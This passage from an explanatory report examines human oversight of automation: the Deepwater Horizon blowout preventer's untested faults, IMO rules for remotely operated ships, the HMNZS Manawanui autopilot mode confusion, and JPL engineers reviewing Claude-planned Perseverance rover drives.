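The crew tested the preventer every week, as US rules required. They could close its blades with a low-pressure function, for when no pipe was in the way, or a high-pressure function, which supplied the force to cut pipe. Each function had its own valve. The rules accepted a test of the low-pressure function alone, so the blades could pass the test every week without anyone using the high-pressure valve, which had the swapped wires.

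No rule required a test of the deadman itself, and the regulator didn't require rigs that hold their position with thrusters, as this one did, to have one. A 2003 study for the regulator had warned that a crew could not check whether a deadman's sensors, batteries and electronics worked, and that the first sign of a fault would be its "failure to operate when needed". Bainbridge's question about who notices when an alarm has stopped working applies here, as does the rising risk in a safeguard that nobody tests.

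Maintainers had at least one good chance to find the swapped wires. Internal emails suggest that someone had rebuilt the valve on the rig. Transocean's instructions for such rebuilds included powering both coils at once, which would have exposed the mistake. Neither Transocean nor the Chemical Safety Board could find a record of this test.

A test of the whole deadman could also have missed the faults. The usual test cuts off power and hydraulic pressure to see whether the blades close. They will close if any one of the four computers completes the sequence, so the crew cannot tell how many of the others failed. Cameron, which made the preventer, had a stricter factory procedure that tested each computer alone. The tester cut the power and then the hydraulic pressure, then repeated the test in reverse order. A pod that wrongly detected a loss of power would start the sequence too early, which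 would reveal the bad wiring.

The Board had seen a similar problem at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion occurred in 2005 after a process unit was overfilled. Technicians there tested a critical high-level alarm every six months by pushing up its float with a rod. This concealed a defect in the float that could prevent rising liquid from lifting it.

### When the blades closed

Both investigations found that the blades had closed on a pipe that was off-center in the preventer. Part of the pipe lay outside the cutting edges, so the blades squashed that part instead of cutting it. The squashed metal held the two halves of the ram apart, and oil kept flowing through the gap. The investigators disagree about when this happened and what had pushed the pipe aside.

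Det Norske Veritas judged that the blades probably closed on the morning of 22 April, after the crew had abandoned the rig. At about 7:30 am, a remotely operated vehicle, steered by a pilot through a cable, cut a plunger on the preventer. This set off the autoshear, a hydraulic trigger that worked without the pods, and video shows the plunger moving. Nearly five hours earlier, a vehicle had cut the pods' cables and hydraulic lines, which should have triggered the deadman if it had not already fired. Det Norske Veritas could not rule out that the deadman had closed the blades.

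The Chemical Safety Board accepts that the autoshear worked but thinks the deadman had already closed the blades on 20 April, minutes after the explosion. In its account, the blades, the last safeguard, punctured the pipe and restarted a flow that the pipe ram had just stopped.

The two accounts rest on different readings of the same valve tests. Det Norske Veritas reported that the yellow pod's valve worked with both coils powered but behaved inconsistently with one, and it suspected deposits that had built up in storage. A few days after it finished its report, a court ordered further tests. These showed that the testers had misunderstood the switches on the test equipment, and had powered both coils when they meant to power one, and one when they meant to power both. With that corrected, the valve always opened on one coil and, with one exception, stayed shut on two. Det Norske Veritas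 ran the new tests, but the court did not allow it to interpret the results.

On its own, the correction makes a closure on 20 April less likely, because the deadman powers both coils. The Board's case therefore depends on the weak 9-volt battery. More than ten months after the accident, that battery still had enough charge at the start of the first laboratory test, at about 21°C, to hold the valve shut. The Board argues that it would have failed in the cold near the seabed, where the water was about 2°C. But the electronics warm their container, and the temperature inside was perhaps 16°C, according to court testimony. The Board calculated that even this was cold enough to affect the batteries, though the margin is much smaller than it would be at 2°C. If the battery was weak but not dead at the start, it might also have died partway through the sequence, as it did in the laboratory, and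 let the valve open late.

A second valve in the yellow pod complicates the Board's account. It had the same wiring mistake and helped control an annular preventer during ordinary drilling. The daily drilling reports record no trouble with it, although the bench tests suggest it should not have worked. The Board found that a wrongly wired valve can open intermittently if one coil receives power slightly before the other. It had no evidence that this happened on 20 April, but could not rule it out.

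The investigators also differ about why the drillpipe bent. Det Norske Veritas concluded that oil and gas flowing up the well had pushed the pipe upwards until a thick joint jammed under the upper annular preventer, and the pipe below it had bowed sideways. The Chemical Safety Board calculated that the flow alone could not have done this. It points to the rise in drillpipe pressure when the pipe ram sealed the well, from 1,200 to 5,730 pounds per square inch at the surface. No pipe is perfectly straight, and the wall on the outside of a slight curve has a larger area than the wall on the inside. High pressure in the pipe therefore pushes harder on the outside of the curve and bends the pipe further. If the pressure outside the pipe is much lower, the pipe can buckle.

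This explanation fits the earlier date better because it does not depend on flow and would have put the pipe off-centre just before the explosion. The Board could not definitively rule out a third cause, the weight of the pipe pressing down after the rig lost its grip on it. It had asked BP and Cameron for data that would have helped settle the matter, but neither supplied it.

20 April is the more likely date, because the Board had the corrected valve tests and a mechanism that could have bent the pipe in time. The date remains uncertain because nobody can establish the state of the battery that night. It matters for crews elsewhere because, if the Board is right about the pipe, a crew that promptly seals a well with a pipe ram can push the pipe out of reach of the blades. BP's and Transocean's manuals both recommended switching from an annular preventer to a pipe ram.

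The pods' faults probably did not cause the spill under either account, because fault-free pods would have closed the same blades on the same bent pipe. The faults would have mattered if the pipe had been straight and the yellow pod's weak battery had been a little stronger.

### Who maintained, tested and oversaw the preventer

Transocean owned the preventer, and its subsea staff maintained it. A 2003 company risk assessment had listed the failure of a preventer component as a possible cause of a major accident. The Chemical Safety Board found no programme of tests that would have caught such a failure in the emergency systems. In the weeks before the accident, Transocean paid for an outside assessment of the rig's condition, whose recommendations included painting, treating corrosion, replacing missing valve handles and recertifying the annular preventers.

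Staff also knew of a limit that no repair could fix. Transocean's manual required the blind shear ram to cut the heaviest pipe in use and seal the well in one operation. For most of the drilling at Macondo, the crew used 6⅝-inch pipe, which exceeded Cameron's latest published limit for the ram's blades. Emails show that at least one senior subsea supervisor knew this. The crew's workaround was to cut the pipe with a stronger ram that could not seal, then close the blind shear ram over the empty hole. The deadman had no such sequence, so the crew could not have relied on it for much of the job, even with fully working pods. By 20 April the crew had changed to 5½-inch pipe.

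BP leased the rig and was responsible for the well. Its own standard called for a documented risk assessment of any limit on the blades' cutting power, but the Board found none from either company. Cameron had designed a valve that a technician could assemble wrongly. The Board suggested colour-coded plugs or, better, connectors that fit only one way. The Minerals Management Service, the regulator at the time, had paid for the 2003 study that recommended a deadman for rigs like this one, but the agency had not required one.

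The Board mainly criticizes BP and Transocean for failing to treat the preventer as equipment on which lives depended. That seems fair, because they had the most direct control over its condition. But the regulator had received a written warning seven years before the accident, and its rules allowed a preventer with two defective pods to pass every required test.

### What the rules require now

The US government broke up the Minerals Management Service after the accident, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over offshore safety. Rigs that hold position with thrusters must now have a deadman. Companies must test the deadman before they lower the preventer, and again after they first install the preventer on the wellhead. The American Petroleum Institute's standard, as the Chemical Safety Board described it in 2014, recommended this second test, on the seabed,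 only when a preventer entered service or within five years of the last such test.

The Board objected that neither the rules nor the standard required crews to test each of the four computers separately. A blowout preventer with the same wiring faults as the Deepwater Horizon's, but with good batteries, could still have passed the required tests.

BSEE's 2016 well-control rule addressed several of the other weaknesses. It required seabed preventers to have two shear rams, a means of centring the pipe between the blades, and a way for the crew to monitor the charge of the batteries in the pods. The Board had already warned that a second shear ram might fail for the same reason as the first, and that the deadman might not be programmed to use it. Centring the pipe addresses the failure at Macondo more directly.

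BSEE revised the requirements again in 2019. Its *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019) lists changes to well design, casing, cementing, real-time monitoring and the equipment for containing a seabed leak, all made under orders from the president and the interior secretary. Under the next administration, the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Well Control Rule to Strengthen Offshore Safety Standards* (2023) announced a rule that revised or rescinded some of the 2019 changes, according to *DOI Publishes Final Well Control Rule* by the law firm Adams and Reese. The official abstract, published by NIST (2023), the US standards institute, explains that the rule clarified what a preventer system must do and altered some equipment requirements. *Final Well Control Rule* (2023), by the law firm Hunton, reports that companies had 60 days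 to comply with most of it. The abstract does not mention separate tests of each computer, the gap the Board had identified.

The regulator may change again. gCaptain's *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* reports a plan to reunite the successor agencies.

Britain, Norway and Australia have broader rules, which require companies to identify all the equipment on which preventing a major accident depends, set a standard for its performance, and have an independent person verify that it meets the standard. Even so, a preventer's ability to cut pipe is hard to test. Under a Norwegian guideline, a preventer should fail less than once in 100 attempts to seal around a pipe or close an open hole, but the guideline sets no figure for cutting pipe. Companies do not regularly test cutting because it can damage the blades, and one successful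 cut would not prove that the next will work.

### Why a second pod added so little

A spare protects against a fault only if the fault does not also affect the spare. Engineers allow for this by splitting each device's failures into independent ones and ones with a shared cause. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of two pods is dead 10% of the time. If their faults were entirely independent, both would be dead 1% of the time. Now suppose that a fifth of the faults come from a shared cause that disables both pods together:

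chance that both are dead ≈ 0.02 + 0.08² ≈ 2.6%

Shared causes contribute 2 percentage points, and independent failures only about 0.6. A third pod would cut the contribution from independent failures to about 0.05 points, but the 2 points from shared causes would remain if those causes disabled all three pods.

The Deepwater Horizon's two pods had the same design, the same owner and the same gap in their testing, but different faults. Investigators never established who had wired the blue pod or when its wires had failed, so there is not enough evidence to say that one technician's habit disabled both pods. The pods were not tested separately, which allowed the fault in each to survive. The Chemical Safety Board saw this as a sign that people had relied too heavily on the redundant design.

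Having different people maintain each pod would reduce the chance of a repeated mistake, but a rig has only a small subsea crew. Testing each computer separately is more practical, and Cameron's procedure shows it can be done. This takes longer than testing the whole system at once, and closing the blades at high pressure too often may wear them out. Even so, the Board wrote that testing the high-pressure function on the seabed from each pod at a suitable interval could ensure that it was reliable.

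## Ships run from the shore and the rules for their operators

Survey and subsea-support vessels carry sonars and robots for mapping the seabed and inspecting pipelines. Some now sail with nobody aboard. A vessel on the surface can stay in radio or satellite contact, unlike an AUV under an ice shelf, so people in a remote operations centre can watch it work and take over the steering. The centre is usually on shore and has screens and controls for one or more vessels.

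Only a limited number of ships are fully crewless or remotely operated, though more and more are completing trials, according to the International Maritime Organization (IMO, 2026), the United Nations agency for shipping. Japan's MEGURI 2040 project, for example, aims to prepare the technology, rules and working methods for commercial use of autonomous ships, but its second stage involves trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026).

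### Inside a remote operations centre

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) sets out how a centre that controls ships from shore should run. The code covers cargo ships, and a company's actual centre may not meet it, but anyone who runs a survey vessel from shore has to fill much the same jobs.

The most senior person is the master, who is responsible for the ship as a captain is at sea. Remote operators keep watch, much as officers do on a ship's bridge. From desks with displays and controls, they monitor the ship's surroundings and machinery and respond to alerts. IMO wants one alert per problem where practicable, and a sound that directs the operator to the display showing the cause. A desk that serves several ships should sort alerts by ship and let the operator transfer a ship's alerts to another desk.

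Each ship has an operational envelope, which sets out the locations, weather, traffic and communications coverage in which it can work safely. If a fault leaves the ship inside its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state but may carry on. If the link to shore drops and the ship can no longer stay inside its envelope, it should enter a fallback state defined by its designers. It has to do this by itself, because the people who would normally give the order can't reach it.

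A survey boat's fallback state might be to stop and hold its position. That is reasonable in open water but dangerous in a busy channel, so a ship may need several fallback states. (Autosub2's abort command, a safe response elsewhere, may have trapped it under the ice.) If no fallback state can handle the problem, people have to turn to a contingency plan.

IMO wants a separate mechanism that can cut the centre off from the ship if intruders break into the centre's computers. The ship should then enter a fallback state, or another site should take control of it.

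Maintainers can do some of their work from shore, such as finding a software fault and restarting the system, but someone has to travel to the vessel to clear a rope from a propeller. The code requires qualified people to be available, on board or remotely, to find the cause of a fault and correct it. They should be able to isolate a system before working on it so that it cannot start up during the work. Major repairs, including software updates that could affect a system's stability, call for a new survey by the authorities.

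Under the code, the master should be physically on board whenever there are "crew or persons on board". Read literally, this means that a technician who boards an uncrewed ship at sea needs a master to come too. A company that planned for only one master, based ashore, would have to schedule repairs at sea for when that master could be on board, or bring the ship into port and agree with the authorities how the rule applies there.

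### How many ships one person can watch

Staffing a desk day and night takes 168 hours a week, more than four people can cover at 40 hours each. Companies therefore have a strong reason to give each operator several ships.

IMO regulates centres that run several ships mainly through approvals. Such a centre needs a separate staffing document for each ship and a joint plan for keeping watch. Every country that issued one of the documents must approve the plan. If a government approved a centre's operators for one ship and the company then adds a second, the government may need to review the assumptions behind its approval.

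A second or third ship matters more than the average workload suggests, because more than one ship can need attention at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each ship needs its operator's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. When one of *N* ships needs attention, the chance that at least one other does too is 1 − 0.95^(N−1).

| Ships per operator | Average share of time busy, if no calls overlapped | Chance that another ship needs attention at the same moment |
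|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5% |
| 4 | 20% | 14% |
| 8 | 40% | 30% |
| 12 | 60% | 43% |

The average workload of an operator with eight ships looks low, but in nearly a third of cases two ships need help at once. Ships in the same storm or on the same satellite link will also tend to need help together, and a power cut at the centre affects every ship the centre runs. The code treats an abnormal condition on more than one ship as an alarm, the more serious kind of alert. In an emergency, dedicated operators should be able to take control of the affected ship until the emergency is over. In a centre with eight ships per operator, a colleague would then have to take over the other seven.

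Staying attentive during quiet hours is a separate difficulty. Bainbridge's warning about long watches on uneventful displays applies fully to monitoring a ship that steers itself across an empty sea. IMO says that watchkeeping duties should keep operators attentive and that staffing should allow for fatigue and rest. Adding ships gives an operator more to do but makes it harder to remember which ship is doing what.

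There is little settled guidance for people who operate ships from the shore. Saudi Arabia proposed that the International Maritime Organization's (IMO) code for autonomous ships cover the interaction between people and automation, but IMO's committee postponed the subject until it has evidence from ships in service. A draft submission to IMO, published by the Council of the EU, records an agreement that labour and social matters for remote operators are the responsibility of the International Labour Organization.

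### What the code asks of masters and operators

IMO adopted the code at its meeting of 13 to 22 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The code is voluntary, so most of its provisions are worded as what companies and governments "should" do. It sets goals and leaves much of the design to the builder. IMO wrote it to be neutral about technology, so it covers both conventional automation and machine learning.

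The code applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). Many uncrewed survey boats are far smaller. IMO invites governments to apply the code to smaller ships as far as practicable, and some countries have their own rules. Britain's maritime safety regulator, the MCA, has a workboat code that covers uncrewed vessels run from a remote operations centre. According to that code, British and international law treat these vessels as a type of cargo vessel. The British industry also has a voluntary code, Maritime UK's *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2022).

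The international code's firmest principle is that a human master is responsible for the ship at all times, however much of the work is automatic. The master may be on shore if nobody is aboard. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one can be responsible at any moment, and each new master needs enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking over. IMO's committee saw no need for separate provisions on which of these duties a master may delegate. This leaves some doubt about how a master can rest during a long voyage, though captains at sea have the same problem and rely on officers of the watch.

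Operators, whether aboard or ashore, should be able to do three things:

- understand and interpret what the system reports;
- supervise it and, as appropriate, check its decisions;
- intervene or override it if required.

The level of human control differs between tasks. The master must approve a voyage plan before the navigation system can use it (human in the loop). Once the ship is under way, the system may steer and avoid other ships by itself while people watch (human on the loop). The navigation override should be simple to use, take effect immediately, and be independent of the system it overrides.

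IMO also wants operators always to be "able and prepared" to take over from an automatic function without risk to the outcome. This is demanding because someone who has been watching four other ships may need minutes to understand a fifth. To allow for this, the code requires "ample time and sufficient information" for a takeover, but an imminent collision or a nearby reef may not allow ample time. A good fallback state gives the operator some time, provided it works.

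The code requires designers to define how the ship enters and leaves a fallback state and to make that response testable, but this requirement does not set a schedule for functional tests. Ships get a full inspection and test at the start and a survey every year after that, but the annual survey includes testing only "as appropriate". A government could therefore accept an annual survey in which nobody cuts the link to shore to test the ship's response. A surveyor would do well to insist on that test, because the Deepwater Horizon's crew tested its blowout preventer weekly without exercising the part that mattered.

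### When the rules may become binding

After collecting experience with the voluntary code, IMO expects to develop a binding one in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The committee kept 2030 as the target for adoption but accepted that it may have to reconsider.

The working group ran out of time in May to design the trial period, known as the experience-building phase, so a committee session in December 2026 is due to take it up. The group is also supposed to design a form for reporting experience and a database to hold the reports. Until those exist, companies have no agreed way under the code to report trouble with a remotely operated ship.

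Training standards will take longer still. The code says that remote operators should have at least the qualifications that the international convention for seafarers requires, plus extra training in remote operations. It leaves governments to decide how the convention's training and watchkeeping standards apply to particular jobs ashore. IMO will issue guidance during the trial period and binding standards later. For now, two countries could reasonably train operators for the same kind of ship in different ways.

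### The loss of HMNZS Manawanui

On 5 October 2024, the New Zealand navy survey ship HMNZS Manawanui was mapping uncharted water near a reef on the south coast of Upolu, Samoa, before a meeting of Commonwealth leaders. It had a full crew, and 75 people were aboard, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025). The IMO code did not yet exist, and it would not have covered the ship anyway because it excludes naval ships. The ship's autopilot was conventional automation that held a heading.

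The ship steered with two azimuth thrusters, propeller units under the hull that swivel to push in any direction. In manual control, which the navy calls "in hand", an officer directed both thrusters from the bridge. In autopilot, the computer aimed them to hold the chosen heading, which the officer's steering commands could not change.

Survey ships sail back and forth in parallel lines. The crew used the autopilot on the lines and manual control for at least some of the turns. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* worked out from the thrusters' movements that the ship changed mode four times between 18:04 and 18:13 that evening. The last change put it in autopilot on a heading of 340°, towards the reef. The times below are from the ship's recorder.

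| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | The ship is in autopilot, heading for the reef |
| 18:14:47 | The officer commands a turn to starboard, and the thrusters do not follow |
| 18:15:20 | An alarm on the electronic chart starts, and nobody on the recording comments on it |
| 18:15:57 | The officer tells his supervisor that he has no steering to starboard |
| 18:16:43 | He orders the thrusters astern at 80% power |
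| 18:17:00 | The thrusters are at full power and still pushing the ship ahead |
| 18:17:20 | The captain reaches the bridge |
| 18:17:59 | The ship first hits the reef, at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | Someone disengages the autopilot, and control returns |

At about 18:15 the ship was half a nautical mile from the reef and moving at about 6 knots. At that speed it would have reached the reef in five minutes, but it hit in about three because the officer had asked for more and more power, first to turn and then to stop, and the thrusters applied it in the direction the autopilot had chosen. The ship travelled another 365 metres over the reef before it stuck. The crew abandoned it that evening, and it caught fire and sank.

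This is mode confusion, an operator's mistaken belief about which control mode a machine is in. The officer thought the ship was in manual control, where a thruster that ignores its lever is broken. Each failed command looked like further evidence of a breakdown, so the crew tried harder and then tried the backup controls. Nothing they saw made it clear that the machine was working as designed. According to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the crew "did not realise Manawanui remained in autopilot".

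The inquiry heard competing evidence about the cause and decided on the balance of probabilities. Its conclusion looks sound because it found no evidence of a power or steering failure, and the thrusters began to respond about 20 seconds after someone switched the autopilot off. In the recording from that moment, someone says "it was in auto and I didn't realise".

A second person was on the bridge to supervise. Nobody had clearly defined the job, although people generally understood that it involved the safety of the survey. Neither the supervisor nor the captain held the navy's endorsement for this ship, and the supervisor had not completed all the thruster courses. The officer at the controls did hold the endorsement, but the inquiry concluded that he had not been eligible for it because his training was incomplete. The supervisor added very little protection because he or she shared the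 officer's mistake. On the recording, the supervisor accepts the officer's account of the problem and suggests other ways to use the thrusters.

The inquiry also found failings beyond the bridge. The person in charge of the survey lacked the qualifications to plan it, and nobody had loaded a navigation plan for it into the electronic chart system. The navy had not formally released the ship for survey work. Better planning might have kept the ship from pointing at a reef with so little room, in which case the same confusion would have caused no loss.

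### Whether a power to override is enough

Everyone who needed the authority to override the Manawanui's autopilot had it. The captain was on the bridge for the last 39 seconds before the ship struck and for the ten minutes afterwards. The override worked as soon as somebody used it, but the crew had no reason to use it sooner because they believed they already had manual control. The authority to override automation therefore helps only operators who know the automation is engaged.

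Under the IMO code, operators should also receive "accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information", with indicators of what the system is doing and confirmation of their commands where necessary. A display that met this standard would have shown the officer that the autopilot was ignoring his command to turn. But the code sets this as a goal, so one designer could claim to meet it with a large warning and another with a small green light among fifty others.

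Remote operators may be more likely to make this mistake than the Manawanui's crew, who could look out of the bridge windows and feel the ship move. When a ship doesn't respond to an operator on shore, the cause might be a broken thruster, a lost link, a delayed picture, a colleague at another desk who has control, or an automatic mode. The operator has more wrong explanations to choose from and fewer clues. However, a control centre can give a second screen to a colleague who isn't struggling with the controls, and that person might notice the automatic mode first.

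One remedy is to have the operator's natural reaction switch off the automation, as pulling the control stick did on Brooks and Sheridan's undersea arm. If a firm movement of the Manawanui's controls had disengaged its autopilot, the officer's first attempt to turn would probably have succeeded. But someone could also knock a lever, switch off the autopilot without noticing, and believe it was still on. A loud signal at every change of mode would reduce that risk, though people may stop noticing it on a ship that changes mode four times in nine minutes.

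A fallback state could help even if no one understood what had gone wrong. The Manawanui left its approved survey area before it hit the reef. Had that area been part of an operational envelope of the kind IMO describes, leaving it would have triggered a preset response, such as stopping. Whether the ship could have stopped in time depends on how close to the reef its planners set the boundary. The fallback system would also need to distinguish a dangerous departure from an ordinary wide turn, or operators would soon want to disable it.

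The bridge already had a navy checklist for a thruster failure, which was what the crew thought they were facing. Its first step was to switch from autopilot to manual, which would have restored the steering even though the diagnosis was wrong. If that failed, the next step was to take all power off the thruster, but the officer kept adding power. Checklists like this are valuable because they don't depend on the operator correctly diagnosing the fault, but people under pressure follow them only if they have practised.

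The Manawanui's crew had planned engineering breakdown drills for that morning but did not hold them because the ship was too close to the reef. A remote operations centre could run such drills on a simulator at any time, and IMO says that training and drills should extend to remote operators as appropriate. The drills should include one in which the ship appears not to respond to its controls even though nothing is broken.

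## Mars rover drives planned by an AI model

The drivers of NASA's Mars rovers plan each drive in advance, and the rover carries it out alone. They cannot take over within seconds, as an operator on shore can with a connected ship, because a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to cover the average distance to Mars of about 225 million kilometres.

In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which operates the Perseverance rover, used Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, to plan the routes of two drives. This was the first time an AI model had done much of that work. Claude planned the routes on Earth, and conventional navigation software steered the rover along them on Mars.

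### Why nobody steers a rover live

The delay varies as the planets move, and it was longer than average during the December drives. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* puts Mars 362 million kilometres away, a distance a signal takes about 20 minutes to travel. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the second drive covered 246 metres in two and a half hours, or about 98 metres an hour. If the rover had photographed a boulder, the picture would have taken 20 minutes to reach a driver on Earth and an order to stop would have taken another 20 minutes to return, by which time the rover would have moved about 65 metres.

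The driver could instead move the rover a little and wait, as people did with the mechanical arms that Ferrell studied. Making the 246-metre drive in five-metre steps would have meant about 33 hours of waiting.

### How people plan and check a drive

Scientists choose the places to study, and JPL's Robotic Operations team works out how to reach them. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team has had up to 60 engineers. The operators are the rover planners, who write the drives. *Perseverance* (Rabie) describes one of them, Vandi Verma, working at 1:30 am in Pasadena, when it was about 6 pm on Mars. She wore 3D glasses to see the terrain.

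The planners study pictures from orbit and from the rover's cameras, along with data on the rover's condition. They lay out a trail of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover takes up a new set of instructions at each one. They can also mark zones that the rover must not enter. They run the commands through a simulation, review the results and send the commands through NASA's Deep Space Network of antennas.

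After the drive, engineers in the Mobility Downlink group examine the data the rover sends back. They have to tell routine stops from serious ones, because the software logs both as faults. In *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025) write that they expect every self-navigated drive to end with a time-limit fault, meaning the rover used all the time it had. The planners can also replay a drive to see which paths the navigation software compared and why it chose one, as JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows for the second December drive.

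The team also maintains the rover remotely by adjusting brake settings, recalibrating sensors and sending new software. JPL designed Perseverance to drive 20 kilometres and tested its motors to 40 kilometres, but by December 2025 the rover had driven more than 42 kilometres. Engineers therefore tested the motors again on Earth, this time to 150 kilometres. They took some of the motors from JPL's working replica of the rover, which left it unable to drive and delayed other engineers' tests of new driving software. JPL still switched the rover to that software in August 2025, with the untested new features turned off.

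### The drives of 8 and 10 December 2025

The engineers first gave Claude data and lessons from years of rover driving through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. To plan the routes, Claude analysed data on the slope of the ground and images from HiRISE, a camera on a NASA satellite orbiting Mars. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and produced a continuous path with waypoints.

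Anthropic reports that Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, then criticised its own work and refined the waypoints. Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates from an earlier Mars mission. Self-review can catch a waypoint that breaks a stated rule, but it is less likely to catch a misread image, because the same model is reading the same image again.

JPL's engineers then reviewed the plans and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. In one place the route ran through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the rover planners divided that part of the route more finely.

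The engineers also ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables (data that a spacecraft reports about itself, such as its position). They used the simulation to test whether the commands would work with the rover's flight software, predict where the rover would be at each point and look for hazards along the way. JPL then sent the commands to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

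JPL says the AI made the routes "without the input of human route planners" and used the same images and data as those planners. Anthropic's account contradicts both points. It is more credible here because it is more specific and because a company promoting its model has little reason to invent human corrections.

Under either account there was a human in the loop, since a person approved every command before it was sent. The planners normally work as operators and write the route themselves, but in this test they worked as supervisors and mostly checked one.

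### What the rover decided for itself

Perseverance chose its own path between Claude's waypoints using AutoNav, its onboard navigation software. As the rover moves, AutoNav repeatedly takes pairs of pictures, builds a height map from them, compares possible paths and picks one that avoids hazards and keep-out zones. A related program, visual odometry, tracks features from one picture to the next to measure how far the rover has actually moved. If the wheels have turned enough to cover ten metres but the rover has moved only five, it is slipping by 50%.

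Software was choosing paths on Mars long before Claude planned drives there. ScienceAlert reports that Perseverance once drove 700 metres without human review. The rover's team often describes more than 90% of its driving as autonomous, but that figure includes drives on which the rover mapped the ground and then followed the path sent from Earth regardless. The rover's AutoNav software was allowed to steer around hazards for about 75% of the distance driven up to December 2025.

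AutoNav uses only what is visible from the rover, so it cannot plan far ahead. It can also be too cautious. For two months in 2024, it could not drive in an area with steeper slopes and more rocks, partly because its settings ruled out any tilt above 16 degrees. People guided the rover through by hand, and engineers later changed the limits.

To follow a route drawn on an orbital image, the rover must also locate itself on that image. Small errors in measured distance add up over a long drive. In February 2026 Perseverance began correcting its estimated position by matching its own pictures to an orbital map. The processor that does this has at least 46 unreliable bits of memory. Maimone and colleagues describe how the team blocked off the bad memory and had the rover repeat the calculation, accepting a position only if two results agree to within about 10 centimetres. On the first full run,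 one attempt failed and the next two matched.

### Which safeguard would catch which mistake

Each part of the system can fail in its own way, and a different safeguard is best placed to catch each mistake.

| Possible mistake | Safeguard most likely to catch it | How the mistake could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes a command that the flight software cannot run | Simulation on Earth | The virtual rover differs from the real one |
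| Claude sends the rover across sand ripples | Engineers with ground-level pictures | The route looks plausible and they accept it |
| Claude misses a rock too small to see from orbit | AutoNav's height map | The drive uses a mode that ignores the map |
| AutoNav treats loose sand as firm ground | Visual odometry, which detects slip | The ground is too featureless to measure movement |

The simulation tests the rover's commands better than it tests assumptions about the terrain. Its half a million variables do not show whether it models the soil correctly. If Claude and the simulation both rely on a map that shows a smooth slope, neither will reveal that the slope is loose. Shared causes of failure limited the Deepwater Horizon's second pod in the same way.

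Human planners also misjudge how much grip the ground will give. In autumn 2024 they chose a route up a slope of 15 to 20 degrees that looked like ground the rover had crossed before. The soil gave much less grip than they expected, and many drives stopped early. They got the rover up by steering towards visible rocks and driving sideways and backwards. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) identifies the same weakness in AutoNav, which assesses the shape of the ground and can approve terrain that makes the wheels slip.

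The slip limit is then the main protection. It usually works because a rover, unlike Autosub2 under its ice shelf, can safely stop and wait for people. Stopping too late can still end a mission. The Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

People sometimes have to relax this protection. In late 2024 Perseverance reached a 75-metre stretch so featureless that visual odometry kept failing, and two drives stopped. For the third, the planners turned off the usual response to such failures and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover is designed to be able to free itself after 20 metres of driving without progress, and the ground had been firm. This exception relied on their knowledge of the rover, and a planner that only draws waypoints would not have made it.

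### How much two drives can show

The December drives showed that Claude could write a route that JPL was willing to send and Perseverance could follow. Two drives are very little evidence of how often it would write a bad one. If one in five of its plans led to a failed drive, two in a row would still succeed 64% of the time.

Engineers corrected the model's routes before the drives and AutoNav adjusted the path during them, so the rover might have arrived safely even if the original routes were mediocre. The edits, the stops and the distance between the planned and actual paths would be better evidence of the model's planning ability than safe arrival. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows both paths for 10 December on an orbital image, but one image is not enough to judge the model.

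The drives were also of ordinary length. In early 2023, Perseverance averaged 170 metres over 26 human-planned drives on easy ground, and in June 2025 it covered 411.7 metres in a day.

The main claimed benefit is speed. According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time spent on route planning. This is a forecast by people involved in the project, and Anthropic does not specify whether it includes the time spent preparing Claude's background material and checking its routes. For example, if Claude cut the time to draw a route from two hours to one, an extra half hour of review would cancel half the saving.

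JPL has better evidence for another program, On Board Planner, which runs on the rover and decides when to do each activity. Chien, Francis and Gaines report in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026) that it has controlled the rover's schedule since October 2023 and cut idle time significantly. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s* (2026) cites a paper that found a rise of more than 10% in the rover's scientific productivity. The mission has an interest in that result too, but the result is based on long use and a comparison with earlier operations.

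To test Claude fairly, JPL would give Claude and experienced planners the same sites, images and deadline. Reviewers would correct the plans without knowing who had written them. JPL would count all the working time, including preparation and corrections. It would record serious errors separately, because saving an hour each day would not make up for stranding a rover.

To distinguish a 10% rate of failed drives from a 20% rate with reasonable confidence, JPL would need about 200 drives planned by Claude and 200 planned by people. At the pace of early 2023, that would take about three years. Data from past drives could make the comparison faster. *Learning to Drive on Mars* presents a dataset from about 500 Martian days of driving, which pairs the rover's pictures with its subsequent slip and tilt. JPL could ask people and Claude to plan routes over the same ground and check which routes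 avoided the slippery parts, though the records cover only the places where the rover went.

### Fewer people to write and check plans

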